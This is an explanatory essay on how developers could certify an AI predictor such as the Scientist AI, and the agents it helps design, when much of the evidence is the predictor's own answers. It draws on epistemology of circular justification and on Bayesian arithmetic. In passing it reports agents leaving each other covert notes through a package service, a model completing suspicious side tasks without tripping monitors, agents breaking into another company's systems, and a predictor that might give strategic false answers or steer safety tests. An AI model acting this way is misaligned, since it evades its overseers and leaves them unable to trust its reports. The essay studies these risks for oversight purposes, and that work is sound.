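# Certifying an AI predictor, or the agents it helps design, with the predictor's own answers

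## The predictor, the agents it would help design, and what must be certified

An AI predictor answers questions with probabilities, and its developers do not train it to bring anything about in the world. Some AI safety researchers want to build a very capable one and use its answers to judge whether other AI systems are safe, especially agents, which take a goal, work out a plan and carry it out with little supervision. The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director. In the near term, such a predictor would monitor agents that people do not trust, and later it would help people design trustworthy ones. At each stage, somebody has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, and much of the evidence may be the predictor's own answers.

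### A query and its answer

A query has two parts: a statement y, which is either true or false, and a context x, which the predictor takes as given. The predictor answers with the probability of y given x. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of a valid statement. With an empty context, a predictor might answer 0.2. If the context includes the fact that a warm front reached Quebec the night before, the answer might rise to 0.7 (both numbers are made up). "Red is the best color" is not a valid statement, because nothing in the world makes it true or false, but a statement that a particular person prefers red is valid.

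Most factual questions fit this form. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives as examples whether a spacecraft will achieve orbit, whether running a piece of source code will pose a security risk, and whether an action will harm humans. A question about harm has the same form as a question about rain, so one network can answer both, but the answers are not equally easy to check. People can check a rain forecast for Montreal against a rain gauge on a known date, whereas they may not learn how much harm a new AI agent does until somebody runs it.

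A chatbot can also give a probability when asked, but Bengio would not rely on it because of how chatbots are trained. Developers first train a language model to continue human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it produce responses that people rate highly. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that both stages give the model goals that nobody chose, because imitating people brings in human drives such as self-preservation and training on feedback rewards whatever gets a good reaction. He compared the predictor he wants to a climate model, whose output stays the same even if it leads people to do something stupid.

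### The Scientist AI in outline

The design changes the training data and the training objective, and keeps most of the rest of current machine learning.

Training text records what people chose to say, and much of it is false or self-serving. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite each item before training so that it is true as it stands. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The dataset would record that the company made this statement on a certain date and leave open whether the product is safe. Bengio and his co-authors call such records communication acts. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements are entered as plain facts. If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, a predictor trained this way should learn more about the people who write such pages, without raising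 its probability that the Earth is flat.

The unattributed claim ("the product is safe") becomes a latent variable, a quantity that the predictor has to infer because no item in the data settles it. Training requires the predictor to consider the truth of every claim asserted in a communication act as a possible explanation for the assertion, alongside motives, habits and other causes. Users can then ask about the claim itself instead of what a person would say about it.

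On top of the data sits some probability theory. The prior, P_0, assigns a probability to every candidate causal model of the world before any data comes in, and it favours models with short descriptions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that introduced the Scientist AI, note that ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior probability by 2^10, or 1,024. The dataset, D_n, contains n observations. Bayes' rule combines the two:

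P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n) = P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n)

P_n, the honest posterior, gives the probabilities that follow from the stated prior and the fixed dataset. Given both, each query has exactly one correct answer under P_n, as long as its context does not contradict them. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for a language as rich as English, so developers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. Q can answer immediately, or it can first generate intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, assign them probabilities, and average over them.

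Training must satisfy a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The objective compares Q only with the fixed data and prior. It never uses what happened after someone acted on an answer, so training never selects a version of Q because its answers led to desirable outcomes.

Every part of certification depends on the difference between three distributions. Q is what the machine outputs, P_n is what the evidence supports, and P\* is the 2026 paper's symbol for the true distribution, which nobody knows. More computing power should bring Q closer to P_n, but only better evidence or a better prior brings P_n closer to P\*.

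The last component is the guardrail, a rule that blocks an output or action when the predicted increase in harm reaches a set threshold. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around Q, queries the same network again for the probability of a given harm if the answer goes out and if it does not. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If Q estimates the probability of harm at 0.1% without the answer and 2% with it, the odds rise about twentyfold and the log-odds by about 3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 withholds the answer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that setting the threshold is a normative choice that belongs to society.

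Most of this exists only on paper. The 2026 paper states requirements for the data processing but does not supply a finished algorithm. Bengio expects early versions to come from fine-tuning existing models and concedes that the mathematical guarantees would not apply to them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

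### From monitor to designer

The 2025 paper lists three uses for a Scientist AI: speeding up science, acting as a guardrail around agents, and helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. The guardrail is the near-term product. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and the system rejects the action if that probability is too high. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, introduce a new one, or interrupt an essential service, and the surrounding system compares those estimates with limits that people set beforehand.

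Bengio and colleagues also want to use the predictor before deployment, to evaluate an agent's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) during training, generate stress tests, and suggest safer modifications, which means the predictor would help design the agent.

In the third use, the predictor would participate fully. Human scientists would ask it whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. The case for using a predictor here rests on one advantage, that "we would be able to trust it". An untrusted agent in the same role might propose code with back doors that its human colleagues cannot find.

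In the interview, Bengio proposes making the agent out of the predictor. For each available action, the system would estimate the probability that the action achieves the user's goal and also meets a safety goal, then use those estimates to choose what to do. He recognises that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could search for questions on which the guardrail errs, much as people search for prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. His solution is to train both functions together in one network and to keep the agent from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. Whether or not that works, the same network would propose an action and estimate the harm it would do.

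In the same interview, Wiblin said that, as he understood it, Anthropic had set its model Mythos to monitor other copies of Mythos. He asked why a developer who does not trust a model should trust it to monitor itself. Bengio agreed with the objection, and he later begged AI companies not to let an untrusted system design the next generation. He can recommend a predictor for that role only because he expects it to be trustworthy, so his plan depends on someone establishing that it is.

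### Two systems to certify

A successor here is any agent that people design, train or approve with the predictor's help, or any later system that an earlier one approved. A developer who follows the plan needs assurance of two different claims, one about the predictor and one about the successor.

The claim about the predictor's answers is that Q is close to P_n on the questions that matter, and that P_n rests on enough evidence about the relevant hazards. The claim about the successor's conduct is that it will not do severe harm with these tools and permissions over this period. Neither claim implies the other. An honest predictor can help design a dangerous agent if its data don't cover the relevant hazard, and a bad predictor can approve a design that happens to be harmless. LawZero's safety theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, but Bengio and colleagues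 expressly exclude agents built on top of the predictor from the theorem's scope.

Now suppose that a developer adopts a simple rule: accept an agent design only if the predicted chance that it causes severe harm within a year is under 1%. The predictor has helped draw up a candidate. The developer then puts the query, with "we deploy this design for a year with the following permissions" as the context x and "it causes severe harm" as the statement y. The answer comes back as 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. (The 1% makes for easy arithmetic. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him.)

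Suppose also that the design is much more dangerous than that. The predictor could still have arrived at 0.1% in three ways.

One is honest error, where Q faithfully reports the 0.1% that the evidence supports, but the evidence is misleading. Lu and Bengio recount that in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately discovered they could leave one another notes in a package-installation service, and used it as a message board. A predictor whose data contained nothing like this might well have given it a tiny probability, and that answer would have been honest. Bengio and his co-authors use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they say that an honest predictor can be mistaken.

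A predictor is poorly calibrated when its stated probabilities don't match frequencies across many answers. If it were well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims it puts at 10% would come true. For example, the honest posterior for the candidate might have been 3%, while Q, which had seen few designs of this type, gave 0.1% because neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Poor calibration overlaps with honest error, since a bad prior can also skew a whole class of answers. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that careful calibration does not by itself prevent deception, because a model can be well calibrated about what people would write and still repeat their falsehoods.

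In strategic falsehood, the predictor's answer depends on the effects that answer will have. Q gives 0.1% because a low number gets the design deployed. A predictor with this fault could be accurate on every question people can check and wrong only on the few harm questions that decide whether a project goes ahead. LawZero's theorem is aimed at this danger and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

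The remedy for honest error is better evidence, for poor calibration it is more training or a correction to the numbers, and for strategic falsehood it is a different way of building the system. But the developer sees the same 0.1% in each case and cannot tell from it which fault, if any, produced it.

The developer needs a certificate, which is the body of evidence and argument on which people decide that a system is safe enough to use. It might contain test results, proofs, inspection of the code, the record of earlier systems, and answers from the predictor. Any answer from the predictor that serves as evidence about the predictor itself or about its own designs is a self-report. The 0.1% is a self-report, and so would be a narrow confidence interval that Q gave when the developer asked how far to trust it on questions about new agents.

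An anchor is evidence that would count against the predictor if the predictor were wrong, and that the predictor does not produce, choose or grade. The Montreal rain gauge is an anchor if people picked the question and read the gauge themselves. If the predictor picks which of its forecasts to check, the check is much weaker evidence, even though the gauge is still accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues use the word in another sense when they hope that the Scientist AI will become a "trustworthy anchor" for a world of autonomous systems. It might serve as an anchor for judging other developers' agents, but it cannot be one for judging its own honesty or the designs it helped to make.

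For the candidate, then, the developer has a limit of 1%, a self-report of 0.1%, and so far no anchor. If the predictor is sound, about one in a thousand designs with that rating would do severe harm within its year, which is well below the limit. But an unsound predictor might have given the same number to a design that should never run. How much is the 0.1% worth to a developer who does not yet know whether the predictor is sound?

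## Where the predictor's own answers enter the certificate

Before deciding how much weight to give the 0.1%, the developer can check what else in the certificate would still stand if the predictor were wrong. One way is to draw the certificate as a graph. Each piece of evidence is a node, with an arrow into it from each thing it depends on. The final node is the conclusion that the design is safe enough to run for a year. A test score, for example, has arrows from the test questions, the program that ran them and the grades, and the grades have an arrow from whoever read the answers.

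*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, mentions a fuller version, the Bayesian belief network, which attaches probabilities to such a graph. The plain graph is enough to show where the predictor's answers enter. Most enter well below the top, at stages that a reader of the finished certificate never sees.

### What the predictor could do at each stage

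The predictor's own answers can first enter through the training data. An internet's worth of documents has to be turned into communication acts, and an earlier version of the predictor is an obvious candidate to do it. If that version records a company's claim that its product is safe as a fact rather than as a claim, the new predictor learns from a false record. Even a perfect match between Q and P_n would not expose the mistake, because both would rest on that record.

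A prediction about "severe harm" is too vague to be true or false until a person or a machine defines the term. If the predictor drafts the definition, it might list deaths, injuries and large financial losses but leave out an agent that copies itself to servers outside the company. The 0.1% estimate could be excellent for the harms on the list, and checking it against later outcomes would not reveal the omission if the people checking used the same list.

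Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to generate stress tests, so it would write some of the test questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated testing looks mechanical but requires many judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to build the test environment. A predictor whose data contained nothing like the OpenAI agents' improvised message board is unlikely to write a test for one. The candidate may pass all thousand tests that the predictor does write, and the certificate will list those passes without showing that a test was missing. A predictor that strategically gives false answers could produce the same gap by steering the tests away from the topics where its answers are false.

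A test also needs a program that sets up the scenario, starts the agent and records what happens. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI acting as a researcher names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test can read the name. (They use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective.) A human researcher would probably not do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. An ordinary bug can do as much damage. If the program logs every crashed run as harmless, every later stage relies on a false log, however carefully it is carried out.

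A fault in the predictor can look most like confirmation when the predictor grades the test runs. Suppose the developer simulates the candidate's first year 2,000 times and 40 of the runs (2%) end in severe harm, twice the limit. If the predictor grades the runs and recognises only 2 of the 40, its grades put the rate at 0.1%, exactly what it forecast. The forecast and the test result in the certificate then agree because the same misjudgement about what is dangerous produced both.

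Combining results can introduce an error into the certificate even if each result is sound. Suppose ten reports each find the candidate safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken would be about one in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is still 20%. If the predictor combines these reports as if they were independent, nobody will find the error by rereading them one at a time. The developer could ask the predictor to pick out the few reports that matter most, but then, as Bowkis and colleagues note, the developer has to trust its choice.

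Finally, people sign the certificate. If the predictor wrote the summary they read, they see only the failures it picked out. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers in a late stage of automation to act like a funding body evaluating the outputs of a grant. The signers add a node to the graph, but if they have read only the summary, the only arrow into that node comes from the predictor.

All of this can happen even if the predictor deceives no one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that, even without deliberate sabotage, AI agents doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly misleading assessment, because the mistakes left after review are the ones reviewers are worst at catching.

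### Two loops

A loop exists when following the arrows backwards from a claim leads to the same claim. Suppose the claim is that the predictor answers harm questions accurately, and the evidence is its score of 98% on a test of harm questions. The predictor graded the test itself, and its grades are correct only if its answers to harm questions are accurate. An unsound predictor might therefore give itself the same score that a sound one would earn. The guardrail in the Scientist AI has a similar structure, since it queries the network whose answers it screens.

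The other loop runs through an agent. While designing the candidate, the predictor compared many variants and kept the one with the lowest predicted harm. The developer then asks how risky the candidate is and gets the answer 0.1%. The same estimate selected the design, so this answer is not an independent check on it. The claim that the agent is safe therefore rests on the claim that the predictor's estimates for such agents are accurate. If the developer then counts the approved agent as another success for the predictor, the claim about the predictor also rests on the claim about the agent, and the argument is circular. The loop is even shorter in Bengio's plan to make the agent out of the predictor.

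### The deletion test

An auditor can test a certificate for circular reasoning by first deleting every node that relies on the predictor being right. The auditor then deletes any node left without enough support, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. Any remaining support for the conclusion does not depend on the predictor being right.

The test allows much of the evidence that the predictor helped produce. For example, it allows a comparison of the predictor's rain forecast for Montreal with a rain gauge, because the comparison is informative whether the forecast was right or wrong. It excludes a grade given by the predictor, because an incorrect grade is useless as evidence.

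The predictor can do most of the work at a stage without making all of that stage's evidence unusable. Suppose it grades the 2,000 simulated years, and people then draw 100 of them at random and read them. If 40 of the 2,000 runs are harmful, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one. Those 100 readings survive the deletion, but the other 1,900 grades do not. If the predictor had picked the 100, those readings would be deleted too.

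Here are two certificates for the candidate, with invented numbers. Both contain the forecast of 0.1%.

| Item | Certificate built on the predictor | Certificate built on outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of severe harm | 0.1%: goes | 0.1%: goes |
| Definition of severe harm | The predictor drafted it: goes | People wrote it before the design work began: stays |
| Simulated years | 2,000 runs, 2 harmful; the predictor wrote the scenarios and graded the runs: goes | 1,000 runs, none harmful; outside testers wrote the scenarios, ran them on their own machines and graded them: stays |
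| Likeness of the scenarios to real use | The predictor rated it as high: goes | Engineers compared the scenarios with logs from earlier agents: stays |
| Sign-off | The committee read the predictor's summary: goes | The committee read the testers' records: stays |

The certificate built on the predictor no longer supports the claim that the candidate is safe. Although its five items agreed with each other, a single fault could have produced them all. The candidate might still be safe, but an unsound predictor could have supplied all of the developer's evidence for that.

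The certificate built on outside tests still supports the conclusion without the predictor's forecast. If 1,000 independent runs produce no severe harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3% (the value of p at which (1 − p)^1000 falls to 0.05). That bound is three times the predictor's forecast but still under the 1% limit. It holds only if the simulations resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way in both, so the engineers' comparison with older logs matters a lot. If they had relied on the predictor to judge whether the scenarios were realistic, the certificate would have lost the support of the 1,000 runs as well.

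### What developers do now

Nobody has a finished Scientist AI to certify, but AI companies already use their models at several of these stages. Their record shows where a model's work enters a certificate. But these models are agents, not Scientist AI predictors, so the record is much weaker evidence of how well a Scientist AI would do the same work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its February report on tests of the model, gives the plainest account of a model helping with its own evaluation. Anthropic writes that it used Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It concedes that this could let a misaligned model influence the tools that measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

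Anthropic judged the risk to be insignificant for two reasons. It believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The deletion test removes any evidence for the second reason that passed through code Opus 4.6 had repaired. There is a stronger case for keeping the results of testing by the UK AI Security Institute and two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, which the system card also covers. The first reason is a judgement about training methods, based on experience with earlier models. Both reasons address only sabotage, so they don't rule out an accidental bug that Opus 4.6 introduced while fixing a test, though the system card reports no case where this distorted a result.

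People made the final decision. Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a capability report, another internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy chose the level of safeguards. One question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Scores below certain benchmark thresholds would have let the company rule this out, but the model had roughly reached those thresholds. The answer therefore came mainly from staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling.

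The survey remains after the deletion because the employees gave their own opinions, but a certificate without loops can still contain little evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the staff survey cited there provides little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

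Anthropic then used Opus 4.6 to help evaluate a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary based on the Mythos Preview system card, Opus 4.6 was one of the judges that scored the later model's mathematical olympiad proofs, and it served elsewhere as a grader and transcript reviewer.

In September 2026, Anthropic extended the practice to measuring its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other work records. Without those ratings, nothing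 would support the 26% figure unless people had also rated a sample of the same records. A government deciding whether AI development should slow down might well rely on the index, even though it is not a safety certificate.

Mint also gives figures for how Anthropic monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Those 50 are the highest-priority cases, so reading them cannot show how much the automated review has missed. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, that model was already better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors.

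METR has since made its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The news agency AP reported that METR's researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. The inputs included the interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models, neither of which depends on Claude's ratings of who led which task.

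There are other dependencies to trace, however. Anthropic supplied the data, and METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Readers cannot trace these dependencies far, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

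Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own checks have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But outside evaluators can also be short of staff. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which the paper calls "often-unreliable". Any findings that rest on those agents' analysis need their own deletion test, applied to the investigators' agents instead of the predictor.

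## What a predictor's word about itself is worth as evidence

Whatever reason a developer gives for trusting the predictor, someone can ask what justifies that reason. Ancient Greek sceptics, including Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century CE, argued that this questioning has only three possible outcomes. The reasons continue for ever, return to a claim the argument has already used, or stop at a claim nobody has argued for. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma.

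In practice, people stop checking at some point, and where they stop matters. A developer might trust the predictor's rain forecasts because they matched a rain gauge, trust the gauge because an engineer tested it, and trust the engineer because people can generally read a scale. Nobody has proved that people can do this, but it would be just as true if the predictor were bad, so it can support a judgement about the predictor.

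### Circular arguments that don't look circular

In the simplest circular argument, the conclusion is also one of the premises. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) describes a kind that is harder to spot. Suppose someone wants to show that sense perception is reliable. They collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking (there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, for example), check each one, and find that 97% are true. None of the premises states that perception is reliable. But somebody had to check for the goldfinch by looking out of the window, at a photograph, or at an instrument reading, so nobody could accept the premises without already relying on perception.

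Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on that source, and he finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic.

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, distinguishes two circular ways of checking whether a source is reliable. One is to ask the source outright, which he calls self-verification. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. The other is bootstrapping, in which you believe the source on other matters and then count each of those beliefs as a success for it. Bootstrapping looks more like a test, so a developer could easily mistake it for one.

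### The fuel gauge

The standard example of bootstrapping comes from Jonathan Vogel (2000). Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Since the reading matches her belief about the tank, she infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

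The gauge works, which makes the example awkward for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. On this view, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified, and every later step is a sound inference from them. She therefore ends up with a justified belief that the gauge is reliable without ever having looked in the tank. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has grounds to think it reliable.

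Roxanne's mistake comes on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full with only an untested gauge to go on. Barnett shows that her last step, generalising from ten days to the gauge as a whole, is not at fault. If the gauge has five possible readings and points to one at random, it will be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. Anyone entitled to believe that the gauge had been right on all ten days would therefore be entitled to trust it.

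Barnett's remedy is to believe each answer only as firmly as one's earlier opinion of the source allows. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing at yes-or-no questions, its next answer has a 75% chance of being right (half of 100% plus half of 50%). That answer deserves 75% confidence if yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. Someone who logs the answers as certainly correct has assumed that the source is perfect, so the log will show a perfect record even if the source was guessing.

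A predictor that grades its own harm test is in the same position as the gauge.

### Tests that cannot go badly

Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, tries to say exactly what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure. He defines a no-lose investigation of a claim by three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
- The investigator knows in advance that the investigation will not justify the opposite claim.
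- The investigator knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it.

Titelbaum argues that, apart from odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification should allow an investigation set up so that it cannot produce evidence against the claim being investigated. His example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. The rumour happens to be true, so every story the king hears is true. It would still be absurd to think that the king has learned anything about the rumour, because he arranged in advance to hear nothing against it.

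Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it. He pointed out that the process by which a person knows that they are conscious could never return the answer "no", yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that nobody begins that investigation without already having justification for the claim, so it fails the opening condition. The reply seems right, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to test the predictor, because that developer starts out not knowing whether the predictor is sound.

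Roger White reached a similar result through probability. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a lecture handout on his argument, describes someone who takes a colour-vision test by writing "this card appears to be red, and it is red" for card after card. The record is not evidence of good colour vision, because no card could have produced a mismatch. It would have been evidence if somebody else had announced the colours. White's opponent James Pryor had endorsed the principle that if a test cannot count against a hypothesis, no result can count in its favour, and White used that principle against him.

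White's main claim in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006) is that an appearance justifies a belief only if one has independent grounds to reject the alternatives that would produce the same appearance. The handout gives his example. While Jack sleeps, an experimenter draws one of three cards at random to decide whether to replace Jack's hands with fakes, leave them alone, or remove them and leave stumps. When Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, the chance that he has fake hands is 1/3. He then lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out stumps and raises the chance of fake hands to 1/2, because fake hands were certain to look like that.

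The same arithmetic applies to the 0.1% harm estimate for the candidate agent. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor gives every design a low figure, and a 90% chance that it gives low figures to all the designs that deserve them and no others. If half of all candidates deserve a low figure, the developer should expect to see one 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). Seeing one raises the chance that the predictor gives every design a low figure from 10% to 18% (0.1 / 0.55).

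The low figure still raises the chance that the design deserves it from 50% to 91%. But most of that increase comes from the developer's existing trust in the predictor. If the developer had started with only 50% trust, the same figure would have raised the chance to 67%.

### The case for some circular support

Forbidding all circular support could make knowledge impossible. Suppose nobody may rely on a source until they know it is reliable. To learn that perception is reliable, a person would need true beliefs to check it against. Those beliefs would have to come from some source, and that source would need checking first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this difficulty, the problem of the criterion, back to the ancient sceptics. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to block bootstrapping leads to scepticism about everything.

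Alston makes a related argument. If a reliable source can justify a belief only when the person is also justified in thinking the source reliable, then the person seems to need justification for thinking that this larger condition is met, and so on without end. At some point it has to be enough that the condition is met, and he asks why it should not be enough at the start that the source is reliable. He concludes that an epistemically circular argument can justify the belief that a source is reliable, provided that it really is.

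Ernest Sosa allows some circular support by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and why they are reliable, and someone can form that view only by using those sources. Cohen and Van Cleve object that reflective knowledge is still too easy to get, since Roxanne could acquire the coherent view by the same steps as before. Michael Bergmann, who also defends some circular support, asks when it is benign and when it is malignant. He argues that if I come to doubt my colour vision, I lose my justification for beliefs about colour, and I can't restore it with an argument that relies on those beliefs.

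Bergmann's distinction matters here because the developer already has a reason to doubt the predictor: a new kind of agent is an unfamiliar input, and neural networks tend to be overconfident on those. The developer is trying to find out whether the predictor is sound, so it doesn't help when a reliabilist says that simply trusting it gives justified beliefs if it is sound. Alston accepted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who rejects the conclusion even in practice. He later remarked that a crystal-ball gazer could also say that if his method is reliable, its record will show it, and he called this offering "a stone instead of bread".

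The comparison with perception also fails in two ways. First, a predictor is not a basic source for most of what it says, because people can compare its answers with outcomes it did not supply. It looks more like a basic source on questions that may have no outcomes yet, such as what a radically new agent would do. Second, a developer can decline to run an agent, whereas nobody can stop perceiving while they wait for a proof that perception works. Alston defended our ordinary sources on the practical ground that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all, and that defence does not apply to a machine that nobody has deployed.

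### The assurance in Bayes' rule

Asking the predictor directly whether it is reliable at least avoids the fault in Roxanne's procedure, since the predictor might answer that it is not. Its answer is therefore some evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much.

Let the developer begin with 70% confidence that the predictor is trustworthy, meaning that its answers about harm are good enough to act on. Suppose that a trustworthy predictor says "I am reliable" 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one says it 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If the predictor gives the assurance, the developer's confidence should become

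(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 71%

If it admits to a fault instead, the figure is

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.035 / 0.065 ≈ 54%

So the assurance raises the developer's confidence by about one percentage point, and the admission lowers it by about sixteen. The developer should expect to hear the assurance 93.5% of the time. The average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 70%, and this average always equals the starting figure. Therefore, if no answer could lower the developer's confidence, no answer could raise it either, which is the principle White used against Pryor.

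The general rule is easier to see in odds. Write a for the chance that a trustworthy predictor gives the assurance and b for the chance that an untrustworthy one does. Then

odds after the assurance = odds before × a / b

The starting odds here are 7 to 3, and the ratio a/b is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a and b are equal, the assurance is no evidence at all, however sincere it sounds or likely it is to be true, because a self-report is evidence only to the extent that a faulty predictor would have answered differently.

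The rule also limits what the developer can gain by finding a more confident predictor. Since a cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/b. With b at 90%, the assurance would raise confidence only from 70% to 72%, even if trustworthy predictors always gave it. For the assurance alone to raise confidence from 70% to 95%, with a still at 95%, b would have to be below about 12%, so at least 88% of faulty predictors would have to withhold the assurance. The developer can't learn b by asking the predictor, because the answer would be another self-report. Someone would have to put the same question to other predictors with known faults.

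Asking repeatedly does not help much, because the answers are no more independent than ten reports that rest on one assumption. The likelihood ratios for later answers are therefore close to 1. If the developer asked in fifty different wordings, heard fifty assurances and multiplied the ratios as if the answers were independent, they would mistakenly reach 97% confidence.

Some of Barnett's cases show how much b depends on the type of fault. On his imaginary island, knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets a man who is equally likely to be either and asks whether he is a knight. A fool says yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability that the man is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3. If the man instead says that someone else is a knight, and that person was also equally likely to be either, the probability that the other person is a knight rises to 3/4. The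 man's word about himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight, while a fool who is wrong about someone else may be calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool.

Suppose there are also knaves, who always answer wrongly, and the three types are equally likely. A knave also says he is a knight, so a yes raises the chance of a knight and the chance of a knave from 33% to 40% each, and lowers the chance of a fool to 20%. The visitor should still expect this person's answers to be right half the time, as before he spoke. An assurance can help rule out a source that errs at random, but not one whose errors make the assurance more likely.

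### Which faults would change the answer

The 90% in the calculation combines honest error, poor calibration and strategic falsehood, which would not all affect the predictor's answer in the same way. The table splits the 30% distrust equally among them. The chances of an assurance are again invented, but they average 90%, so the totals match the calculation above.

| Condition of the predictor | Before asking | Chance that it says "I am reliable" | After the assurance | After an admission of fault |
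|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 70% | 95% | 71.1% | 53.8% |
| Honest error | 10% | 90% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Poor calibration | 10% | 81% | 8.7% | 29.2% |
| Strategic falsehood | 10% | 99% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

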